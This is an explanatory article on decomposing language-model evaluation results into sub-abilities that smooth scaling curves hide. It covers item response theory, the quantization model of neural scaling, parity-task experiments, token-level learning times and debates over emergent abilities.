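# Decomposing AI evaluation results to find sub-abilities that aggregate scaling curves hide

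## What does it mean to decompose evaluation results into sub-abilities?

Developers and outside researchers evaluate a language model (a program that has learned to predict text, and can therefore answer questions or write code) by giving it a fixed set of problems, called a benchmark. They mark the answers and usually report one average score. A scaling curve plots that average against the models' size or the computation used to train them. On most scaling curves, bigger models score higher, and the improvement is regular enough to extrapolate. Decomposing the results means examining whether the individual answers behind the average reflect several distinct abilities, each of which improves over its own range of scale. The methods come mostly from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, where researchers have questioned for over a century whether one number can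 describe what a test-taker can do.

### The response matrix

Decomposition starts with a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. An item is a single question, task instance or predicted token on which a model gets a score. The models in the rows are the model population. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) begin with a matrix of 100 models by 1,000 questions, rank the models by their row averages, and ask whether this measures anything. A much smaller, invented matrix shows why they ask. Four models each answer an easy and a hard addition problem and an easy and a hard history question, and 1 stands for a right answer.

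| Model | Easy addition | Hard addition | Easy history | Hard history | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A, B and C tie in the last column, which doesn't show how their answers differ. A can add but knows no history, B knows history but can't add, and C answers only the easy questions correctly. The rows of A and B seem to reflect two separate abilities, while C's row seems to reflect a single ability that fails above a certain difficulty.

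The loss is harmless if success depends only on the gap between one ability and the item's difficulty, and every item separates strong from weak models equally sharply. These are the assumptions of the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory (IRT). IRT is a family of statistical models that give the chance of a right answer from an AI model's ability and an item's properties. Truong and Koyejo go through the proof that, under the Rasch model, the number of right answers contains all the information in the row about that ability. In the formula for the probability of a whole row, ability multiplies only the count of right answers, so once the count is known, knowing which items were right adds no information about ability. Under the Rasch model, A, B and C are therefore equally able and their different patterns are luck. If some items discriminate more sharply than others, or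 if there are two abilities, the plain average loses information.

A leaderboard that averages over several benchmarks relies on further assumptions, which Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) list in *AI Cartography*. Each benchmark must measure roughly one thing, the benchmark totals must be comparable indicators of a smaller set of capabilities, and the items must be locally independent, meaning that for models with the same abilities, the result on one item doesn't help predict the result on another. In data on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, they found items that violate local independence.

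Often nobody can check, because evaluators routinely discard the matrix of item-level results after computing the average, a practice that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes. Many analyses therefore use whole benchmarks, rather than individual items, as their columns. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, does so for this reason. It acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, even though no answer has changed.

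### Success as a function of scale

Scale can mean a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), its training data, or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Here it means compute. Since compute varies by many factors of ten, the natural horizontal axis is its logarithm, x = log10(compute). The usual description of how success on an item changes along that axis is the logistic curve:

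p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − t)))

The threshold t is where the chance of success passes one half, and the slope s sets how steeply the chance rises. With a slope of 4 per factor of ten, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by e^4, about 55. The chance is 0.12 at half a factor of ten below the threshold and 0.88 at half a factor of ten above it. On multiple-choice items with four options, a model that guesses at random is right about a quarter of the time, so the curve starts near 0.25 and the midpoint of its rise is near 0.63 instead of 0.50. A sub-ability is a skill that some items need and others do not, and that models can have to different degrees. Its entry scale is the scale at which success on its items reaches half of its full rise, a definition that applies whether or not guessing raises the floor.

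IRT uses the same curve but puts ability on the horizontal axis instead of compute. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT to the results of 6,612 checkpoints (saved states of models during training) on 37,682 questions and found that estimated ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If ability is a·x + b, where x is the logarithm of compute, an item of difficulty z and discrimination d has its threshold at x = (z − b)/a and a slope of d·a. The constants a and b depend on the model and its training, while z and d depend on the question. An entry scale therefore always depends on the training recipe, and a better recipe moves it to lower compute.

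The logistic curve is an assumption, and some items don't fit it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* checks this on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by sorting 66 models into six bins by their score on the rest of the test. One item became steadily easier from the weakest bin to the strongest, but on two others, some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) draws similar curves for individual items, sampling several answers from each model and ordering the models by measured performance.

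### Five sub-abilities behind a straight line

A hypothetical benchmark has equal numbers of items for each of five sub-abilities. Each sub-ability has a logistic curve of slope 4, and their entry scales are 10^20, 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations. The table below shows success, with one column for each entry scale.

| Training compute | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10^24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
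| 10^21 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 10^21.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 10^22 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 10^22.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 10^23 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The average rises by 0.10 at every step and stays within about half a percentage point of a straight line between 10^21 and 10^23. The sub-ability in the middle column rises from 0.12 to 0.88 between 10^21.5 and 10^22.5, but the average doesn't show this jump because neighbouring sub-abilities are finishing or starting their own rises around the same time. The quantization model extends this idea to a very large number of small skills. A benchmark with no sub-ability structure could produce the same line. If every item had the same gentle curve, with its threshold at 10^22 and a slope of 0.85, the average would also be 0.30, 0.40,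 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 at these five scales.

Real models have shown something like the pattern in the middle column. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) contrast the smooth improvement in language models' general prediction error with the accuracy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% right, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. They compare this to weather, where single days vary far more than seasonal averages. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The scales in their list run from about 10^20 operations, for eight-digit addition with written-out working, to 2.5 × 10^24, for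 judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. These scales mark where performance first exceeds chance or a technique first helps, which is earlier than an entry scale as defined here. For example, they list three-digit addition as emerging with the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, at 8% success, but accuracy reaches half of its full rise somewhere between that model and the 175-billion one. They also warn that the scale at which an ability emerges isn't fixed, since better data can lower it.

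The numbers in the five-column table also fit a single ability tested at five levels of difficulty, and this ambiguity is the main reason the subject is hard. If ability equals 4x and the five difficulties are 80, 84, 88, 92 and 96, the Rasch model gives every entry. Truong and colleagues use essentially this form, one ability and many difficulties, to predict benchmark scores. Adding more models that differ only in compute would not help distinguish the two interpretations, because such models pass the items in the same order under both. It would help to include models that break this order, such as one trained mostly on code that succeeds on the 10^23 items and fails many of the 10^21 items. Models A and B in the first table are a pair of this sort.

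### What a factor or a tensor component should recover

Suppose the benchmark has twenty items for each sub-ability, and the population includes models that acquired the sub-abilities in different orders. A model's results on the twenty items with entry scale 10^22 will then tend to agree with each other more than with its results on the other eighty. A factor is an unobserved variable that an analyst infers from such correlations across models. Each item has a loading, which measures how strongly it depends on the factor, and each model has a position on the factor. Ideally, the analysis finds five factors, each with high loadings on its own twenty items and loadings near zero on the rest, and a plot of the models' positions against compute shows where each sub-ability appears. However, items that are merely equally hard can also form a factor, a complication discussed later.

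A tensor is a table with three or more axes. If researchers train the same series of model sizes several times, with different data or different random starting points, the results form a tensor whose axes are training runs, items and model sizes. Tensor decomposition expresses this table as a sum of components. In the simplest version, CP decomposition, each component is the product of one profile per axis. Neuroscientists use the method on recordings of neurons. In *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction*, each component has a profile over neurons (which cells belong to the group), over time (how the group's activity changes within a trial) and over trials (how active the group is in each). For the evaluation results, the component for the middle sub-ability would have an item profile concentrated on its twenty items, a size profile rising through 0.02, 0.12,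 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and a run profile showing how strongly the sub-ability appears in each run. Researchers could read the entry scale directly off the size profile.

Either method is useful only if a few factors or components account for most of the variation in the table. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) explicitly treats this as a structural assumption that a small number of hidden dimensions drives models' performance, not just as a computational convenience.

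### Three claims that are easy to run together

Saying that an evaluation "contains sub-abilities" can mean that the average hides differences between items, that those differences form a few groups, or that the groups are skills inside the model. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and people often present evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one.

That the average hides differences between items is nearly always true and cheap to show. Two items with different curves suffice.

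Even so, the differences might well not form a few groups. Each of a thousand items might vary independently, or all of them might differ only in difficulty. The evidence has to come from which items' scores rise and fall together across models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence at the level of whole benchmarks. Skill-specific patterns, which vary between benchmarks and between model families, described scaling better than one aggregate law did.

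Grouping alone cannot show that the groups are skills inside the model, because that is a claim about causes. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) finds that clustering tasks and classification tasks, which people had taken to be similar, load on different factors, and concludes that they measure fundamentally different latent skills. That may be right, but groups can also form for other reasons. The item-level study that tested MMLU also factor-analysed a set of simple deduction puzzles from bAbI, an older collection of artificial reasoning tasks. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily fears. The items fell into three clean clusters that followed the answer word. One cluster contained all 240 items with the answer "sheep", another contained 326 of the 332 "wolf" items, and the third contained the "mouse" items and nearly all the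 "cat" items. The clusters seem to reflect the models' tendency to favour particular animals rather than any skill at deduction.

Truong and Koyejo frame the underlying issue using psychometrician Denny Borsboom's view that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On the rival network view, items influence one another directly and a factor is only a convenient summary of the pattern. Test results alone often cannot distinguish these views, so evidence that a skill exists inside the model has to come from elsewhere, such as an intervention on the model.

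### Why anyone wants the decomposition

The highest-stakes reason to decompose results is to foresee new capabilities. Ganguli and colleagues worried that harmful capabilities, absent from smaller models, might appear at scale with little warning, and a steady average does not rule this out. In the five-column table, a developer with a model at 10^22 operations could forecast the average of 0.70 at 10^23 almost perfectly without knowing that one sub-ability was about to jump from 0.02 to 0.50. How much decomposition helps here is less clear than its advocates sometimes suggest. Factors are derived from variation in scores across models, so they cannot reveal a sub-ability if every model fails every item that tests it. Finer scoring can help a little. Wei and colleagues found that the probability models gave to the correct answer was already improving at scales where the share of right answers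 was stuck near chance, though this did not let them predict when the jump would come. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) had more success in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They plotted many more models, from many families, against a few summary measures of capability, and found that several supposedly abrupt abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that they could forecast from weak models.

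Choosing tests is a more modest use, and a better established one. Items with entry scales of 10^20 and 10^24 operations do little to help compare two models near 10^22, since both models will pass nearly all the 10^20 items and fail nearly all the 10^24 items. Truong and colleagues use this fact to pick the most informative question at each step. With 50 questions per benchmark, they ranked training-data mixtures about as well as standard methods did, or better, on seven of ten benchmarks. On the other three, the method found no usable trend, which they attribute to items being too similar in difficulty and discrimination. A breakdown by sub-ability also separates models that tie overall. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) reports such cases from a tensor factorization of ratings of generative models.

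Decomposition also helps interpretability researchers, who try to work out what computations happen inside a model, choose which models to examine. If a sub-ability's entry scale is 10^22 operations, they would compare the models at 10^21.5 and 10^22.5 on that sub-ability's items. The same reasoning applies to checkpoints within a single training run. The average rises by 0.10 at every step, so it gives no reason to prefer one pair of models to another.

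## How can many abrupt gains add up to a smooth scaling curve?

The invented benchmark gave a straight line because the entry scales of its five sub-abilities were exactly a factor of ten apart. Nothing guarantees such even spacing among the skills a language model needs, yet real scaling curves are smooth too. Most plot loss, a penalty that is small when the model gave a high probability to the word that came next. Loss usually follows a power law, meaning that its excess over some floor is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters or another measure of scale. On logarithmic axes, this excess falls along a straight line. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way for sudden gains to produce such a line.

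They call the units of what a model learns quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum is an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as a single fact or the knack of continuing a numbered list. Their account rests on three hypotheses:

- Skills are discrete. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has.
- Models learn quanta in order of usefulness, so scaling up moves a model further down one common list. (A common order has awkward consequences for factor analysis, which come up later.)
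- The frequencies with which text calls on the quanta follow a power law. Text needs a few of them constantly and a very long tail of them rarely.

### From frequencies to a power law

Number the quanta k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most used to the least. Under the frequency hypothesis, the chance that a randomly chosen prediction needs quantum k is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the chances add up to 1. With α = 0.4 this sum is about 3.1. The first quantum then matters for 32% of predictions, the tenth for 1.3% and the hundredth for 0.05%.

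Two simplifications make the loss easy to compute. Each prediction needs only one quantum, and the loss on those predictions drops from b to a when the model learns it, with the same a and b for every quantum. A model that has learned the first n quanta has the loss

L_n = a·(p_1 + … + p_n) + b·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Since the chances add up to 1, this equals a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …). The floor is a, and the excess above it is proportional to the share of predictions that need a quantum the model lacks. For large n an integral approximates that remaining sum. The integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α, so

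L_n − a ≈ (b − a)·n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1))

This is a power law in the number of skills. With α = 0.4, doubling n multiplies the excess loss by 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76, a cut of about 24% whether the model goes from 100 skills to 200 or from a million to two million. Halving the excess takes about 5.7 times as many skills.

The steps disappear because each one removes only a small fraction of the remaining excess loss. Once n quanta have been learned, the next removes roughly α/n of it, which is 3.6% for the eleventh quantum, 0.4% for the 101st and 0.04% for the 1,001st. This smoothness depends on the frequencies following a power law. If each quantum were half as frequent as the one before it, each would remove half of the remaining excess, and the curve would have visible steps however many quanta there were. The assumption that a and b are the same for all quanta matters much less. When Michaud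 and colleagues let the initial loss be larger for rarer quanta, they still got a power law, with a slowly varying logarithmic correction.

Relating the number of skills learned to scale takes further assumptions. If every quantum occupies the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the excess falls as N^(−α). The excess falls more slowly with training data, because rare skills need a lot of it. Suppose a model must see τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of quantum k, so the last quantum the model learns satisfies D·p_n = τ. That makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.4 the data exponent is 0.29, so doubling the data cuts the excess by 18%. On these assumptions, a quantum's frequency determines the scale at which a model learns it, which is why Michaud and colleagues suggest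 that estimating how often a skill would help in the training text could forecast when it will appear.

Published exponents offer a rough check on the quantization model. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, which *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) takes as a premise, has an exponent of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. From 0.34, the quantization model predicts 0.25 for data, which is closer to 0.28 than a prediction of equal exponents would be. But Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and found them too messy to support or contradict the model. Their version also treats parameters and data as separate bottlenecks. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two into one formula, in which both limit the number of skills a model can learn, but it presents this combination only as a smooth interpolation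 between the two limits.

### Five hundred parity subtasks

To test whether a neural network could behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a task whose quanta they knew in advance, called multitask sparse parity. The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. The network receives 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and its position indicates which of 500 subtasks to solve. The other 100 are random task bits. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the right answer is the parity of those three. If subtask 2 uses task bits 7, 40 and 91, the network has to learn this from examples and ignore the other 97 task bits. The frequencies of the subtasks in the data follow a power law with α = 0.4.

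The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. In separate runs, the researchers varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, training steps and data, but the loss on individual subtasks stayed flat and then dropped abruptly. A wider network solved more subtasks instead of doing slightly better on all of them, and the frequent subtasks generally came first. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, ran a similar experiment with 64 parity tasks and found that the drop in the total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median drop on a single task.

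The exponents matched less well. Time to learn a subtask should have been proportional to 1/p_k, but it grew more slowly, as p_k^(−0.81), so the loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. For small values of α, the data exponent was also well above the prediction. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to stopping training when the test loss was lowest, before the network had learned some of the subtasks. The number of subtasks the network learned grew with data about as predicted.

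A more serious reservation is that the parity task all but guarantees abrupt gains. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits still has no better than an even chance of the right answer, because the third bit flips the parity half the time. The experiment is good evidence that abrupt gains with power-law frequencies add up to a smooth curve in a trained network, but it tells us almost nothing about whether language skills are learned abruptly. Minniti and colleagues concede that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

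Their work also weakens the hypothesis that models learn skills in one common order. They derive that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network can already do, divided by how often the skill is needed in the data. To test this, they built parity tasks in which the answers to some tasks can be used to compute the answers to others. When the composite tasks appeared in the data 1.1 times as often as their components, networks learned the components first. When they appeared 5 times as often, networks learned most of the composite tasks first, apparently without building on the components. So two developers who train on different data could produce models that learn the same skills in different orders, which is the variation that a decomposition needs.

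### Predicting the later skills from the first

The quantization model assumes that skills switch on but does not derive this from how networks train. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives it for the parity task. The paper represents each skill as a function that equals the parity (+1 or −1) on its own subtask and 0 on all others. Its simplified model already contains these functions and only learns how much weight to give each one. The model's output is the sum of these functions, each multiplied by its weight. The weight for skill k is a_k·b_k, the product of two adjustable numbers.

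The product makes the learning abrupt. Training changes a_k at a rate proportional to b_k and the other way round, so while both are tiny almost nothing happens. As they grow they speed each other up, and they level off once the skill is complete. The strength of skill k, as a fraction of its final value, follows

r_k(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/r_0 − 1)·e^(−c·p_k·T))

where T is training time, r_0 is the strength at the start and c is a constant that includes the learning rate. This is again a logistic curve, this time in training time. Since T appears only multiplied by p_k, all skills that start equally weak follow the same curve, stretched in proportion to 1/p_k. With α = 0.6, the fifth skill takes 5^1.6, or about 13, times as long as the first.

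A real network also has to learn which bits matter. Nam and colleagues represent this extra work with a single constant, which they fitted to a two-layer network trained on one skill. With no further fitting, the formula predicted roughly when four more skills would appear in a network trained on five. They repeated the procedure for the other two resources and found that one skill needed about 800 examples and about four hidden neurons. The 800-example figure implies that the first of the five skills should appear after roughly 1,350 training examples in total, and the fifth after about 17,700. In a transformer, the architecture behind language models, the time at which each skill appeared grew with k at the predicted rate.

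The solution also covers training compute, which the original derivation left out. Learning n skills takes parameters in proportion to n and training steps in proportion to n^(α+1). Compute therefore grows as n^(α+2), and the excess loss falls as compute^(−α/(α+2)). With α = 0.4, doubling the compute cuts the excess loss by only 11%.

This is the kind of forecast that the developer in the five-sub-ability example needed, but it depends on information that nobody has for language. Nam and colleagues knew every skill's frequency, all the skills were equally hard, and no two ever applied to the same input. Even so, real networks took longer than predicted to finish learning a skill, because several neurons shared it and learned at different speeds. The results for network width also varied a lot between runs, and some networks learned a rare skill before a common one. In *Emergence and scaling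 laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) relax one restriction by analysing a two-layer network that must discover for itself the relevant directions in the data. They still find that single neurons learn in sharp transitions while the total improves smoothly.

The exponents also depend on how the network learns, though. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes discrete skills, but has the network learn them one after another. The loss then falls equally fast with parameters and with training steps, whereas the quantization model predicts a slower fall with steps. If measured exponents differ from the predicted ones, the assumed learning dynamics could therefore be wrong even if skills are discrete.

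### When the skills come in combinations

Arora and Goyal reason in the opposite direction, taking the smooth scaling law as given and asking what it implies about skills. In their theory, a piece of text, from a paragraph to a few pages long, requires a random set of k skills, and multiple-choice questions test whether a model understood it. They assume that errors on these questions track the model's excess loss. Competence on a skill is the model's success rate on texts that need it, so a skill need not appear abruptly. They prefer the term "slow emergence" for what happens on most tasks.

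A model with lower overall loss might still concentrate its errors on a few skills, or spread them so that most skills have high error rates. Random graph theory limits how many skills can have high error rates. Because each text draws its skills at random, a small set of misunderstood texts cannot make up a large share of the texts for most skills at once. The resulting guarantees have the form "at least 80% of skills have errors in at most 16% of their texts".

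The same argument extends to combinations of skills. Under the Chinchilla law, a tenfold increase in both parameters and data roughly halves the excess loss. If this takes the share of misunderstood texts from 10% to 5%, and the texts are then joined at random into pairs, at most 10% of the pairs contain an error. Each pair of texts contains k random pairs of skills, so the mathematics that applied to single skills at 10% now applies to pairs of skills at the larger scale. Another tenfold increase brings groups of four skills to that level. Ten thousand skills form about 4 × 10^14 groups of four, more than any training set could cover, so a model that handles even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways absent from its training data.

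The argument depends heavily on skills being mixed at random, and it assumes the scaling law, so it cannot explain it. It matters for decomposition because it implies that an item can become solvable late without testing any new skill. If an item needs four skills that succeed independently, a model passes it 6% of the time when each skill succeeds 50% of the time, and 66% of the time when each succeeds 90% of the time. An analyst who saw only the late rise could easily mistake the combination of skills for a separate sub-ability.

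### Smooth totals from smooth parts

Under the quantization argument, abrupt gains can add up to a smooth total, but a smooth total doesn't imply abrupt gains, as the invented benchmark showed. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) describes a mechanism that produces smooth scaling without them. Language models represent each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. A model has far more features to represent (words, concepts and so on) than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlapping features interfere with each other and cause errors.

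Liu and colleagues studied a small network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it, and they controlled how much superposition it used. With little superposition, the network represented the most frequent features and ignored the rest. The loss was then the total frequency of the missing features, and it followed a power law only if the frequencies did, which is equivalent to the quantization model. With strong superposition, the network represented all the features at every width, and widening it reduced the interference between them. The squared overlap between feature vectors in m dimensions is typically about 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the loss. The loss fell this way whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a linear decline, except when the power law was very steep.

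They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps between the models' output vectors for different tokens shrank roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. These results are suggestive, but they mainly concern the output layer and use tokens as a stand-in for features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such measurements do not identify what drives the loss throughout the network.

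In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of data scaling that also doesn't rely on discrete skills. Words far apart are only weakly correlated, so a model needs more data to make use of more distant context. The researchers measured how fast these correlations weaken with distance and how much longer contexts reduce uncertainty about the next word. Using only these two quantities, and fitting nothing to the scaling curve, they predicted the data exponents of models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, and the predictions matched well. Predictions from short contexts improve earlier than those from long contexts, yet all the curves nearly coincide after rescaling. Improvements at different scales can thus come from one process that gradually extends to longer contexts, much as a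 single improving ability can solve easy items first and harder ones later.

It is hard to decide between these accounts using curves for individual predictions, because the quantization hypothesis can explain both sudden and gradual drops in loss. Under the hypothesis, a sudden drop in the loss on a token comes from one quantum, while a gradual drop, which most tokens show in the Pythia language models, comes from several quanta that contribute at different scales. Michaud and colleagues admit that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and they call universal discreteness probably their riskiest assumption.

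## Do individual questions and tokens improve at different scales in real language models?

Individual questions and tokens do improve at different scales, as any table of item-level results shows. It is harder to find out whether a single item improves in one step or gradually, whether that step comes at the same scale in every training run, and whether items that improve together share a skill. Researchers have mostly studied these questions through models' outputs rather than their internal computations. Much of this work dates from 2023 and 2024, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 have complicated its conclusions.

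### Token losses in the Pythia models

After their parity experiment, Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a suite of open language models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. They measured the loss of seven models on about 10 million tokens of test text. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers). Across the six smallest models, average loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, so doubling the size cut the loss by about 6%. The largest model didn't fit this trend, and they left it out of the estimate.

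Individual tokens behaved less regularly. Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if it depends on one quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene. The loss on such a token drops at a single model size. Most tokens improved at several sizes, and they call these polygenic. Every problem in the parity task was monogenic by construction, but tokens in natural text seem to fall on a continuum between monogenic and polygenic. Both terms assume that quanta exist. A loss curve shows only the model sizes at which the prediction improved, so separating the contributions of different quanta to a polygenic token requires more information. Projected-loss clustering, described later, is meant to provide it.

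The Pythia losses also didn't form two clusters, one for solved problems and one for unsolved ones, as losses did in the parity task. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but they contributed little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000. The lack of two clusters rules out the simplest quantization model, in which every token has the same loss before learning and the same loss after it. Skills could still be discrete, because the clusters would blur together if the losses before and after learning differed from token to token.

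Michaud and colleagues had only one training run at each size. They warned that a sharp drop on one token might be noise, and that the average over several runs might fall smoothly.

### One learning time for each token

Three years later, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, repeated this kind of analysis with more than 110 training runs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens supplied loss curves over training steps. Fifty runs of a 290-million-parameter model supplied curves over the amount of data, and sixty models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters supplied curves over model size. To each token's losses they fitted a falling logistic curve:

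loss(a) ≈ floor + Δ·(1 − 1/(1 + e^(−λ(a − τ))))

Here, a is the number of steps, the amount of data or the model size, Δ is the total drop, and λ is the steepness of the drop. The midpoint τ, called the token's learning time, is in effect an entry scale for a single token.

The average loss falls at the average of the individual tokens' rates, and each token contributes only while a is near its own τ. If all the drops have the same shape, the rate at any point depends on how many tokens have their learning time nearby. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing every token's drop with one average shape and keeping only the learning times. The reconstructed rate closely matched the measured one for steps, data and model size. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later.

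This is good evidence that different tokens improve at different scales, but weaker evidence that each improves in one step, because the fitting procedure assigns exactly one learning time to every token, however its loss fell. A token that improved at three separate scales gets either one broad curve or a curve fitted to its largest drop. Wang and colleagues describe the logistic curve as a way to extract the dominant event. They also compared the shapes of the drops after grouping tokens into 40 bins by learning time, and bin averages can look alike even when the drops of individual tokens within a bin differ.

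The learning times were useful for training. The researchers estimated them for a billion tokens. They then continued training a 290-million-parameter model from step 2,000 on a new mixture of text, which favoured passages with many tokens whose learning times fell between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

### Does all-or-nothing scoring create the jumps?

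Loss changes continuously, but most benchmarks mark an answer right or wrong. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this kind of scoring produces the sudden gains that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and that the gains disappear with smoother metrics or larger test sets. For example, a ten-token answer might count as right only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of a right answer rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. For a two-token answer, it rises from 36% to 64% to 90%. Questions with long answers can therefore seem to test an ability that appears late, even if they have only the length of their answers in common.

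Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, agreed that ordinary tests are too coarse to detect early progress. A model with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 will almost certainly score zero if it gets one attempt at each of 200 questions. But they objected to changing the metric, because people who use a model to write code want to know how often the code works, and a smoother metric doesn't explain why that rate suddenly rises. Their alternative, PassUntil, still marks each answer right or wrong, but takes enough samples to measure very small success rates. The evaluator samples answers to a question until r of them are correct, usually one or two, and estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. If the model still hasn't succeeded after a large number of attempts, such as 100,000, sampling stops.

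In a pilot with four small open models, most questions from two difficult tasks turned out to be solvable given up to 10,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues then trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. The small models had success rates of around 10^(−5), and these improved steadily with size. The researchers derived a formula for the improvement. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the loss on each token falls towards zero as a power law with the same exponent, the success rate is

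P(N) = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c depends on the task. Suppose P starts at 0.001% and each tenfold increase in N divides the exponent by four. The success rate then goes to 5.6%, 49% and 84%. An ordinary test would show a sudden ability, although nothing sudden has happened to the losses. Using the smaller models, Hu and colleagues predicted the code-writing success rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter model with a deviation of 0.05%.

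They also found that one curve for a whole test can be misleading, because small models may already solve the easy questions almost every time while barely beginning to solve the hard ones. They proposed fitting a separate curve to each question and averaging the predictions. On some tasks, success rose faster than the formula allows, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. They suggest this may be due to several circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a computation. PassUntil isn't suited to multiple-choice questions, because random guessing succeeds often enough to hide small improvements.

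### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Flat averages on multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, and *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) proposed one. Wu and Lo tested 56 models on MMLU and on five tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests. On all six, accuracy stays flat over a wide range of compute and then rises sharply. Instead of accuracy, they used the score −(1 − p)², where p is the right option's share of the total probability the model gives to the options. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even spread over four options scores −0.56.

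They sorted the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by the average score of the models below the take-off point. On the hardest questions, scores first got worse with compute and then improved, in a U shape. On the easiest questions, scores improved, got worse, and then improved steadily. Below the take-off point, these trends roughly offset each other, so the average hardly changed. Accuracy took off at about the scale where scores on the easy questions started to improve again.

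One of the hard questions asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the correct option and 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question lacked the word "doesn't". This scores −0.67, so a model that recognizes the physics but overlooks the negation does worse than one that guesses. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, in which the test error of neural networks falls, rises and falls again as the networks grow.

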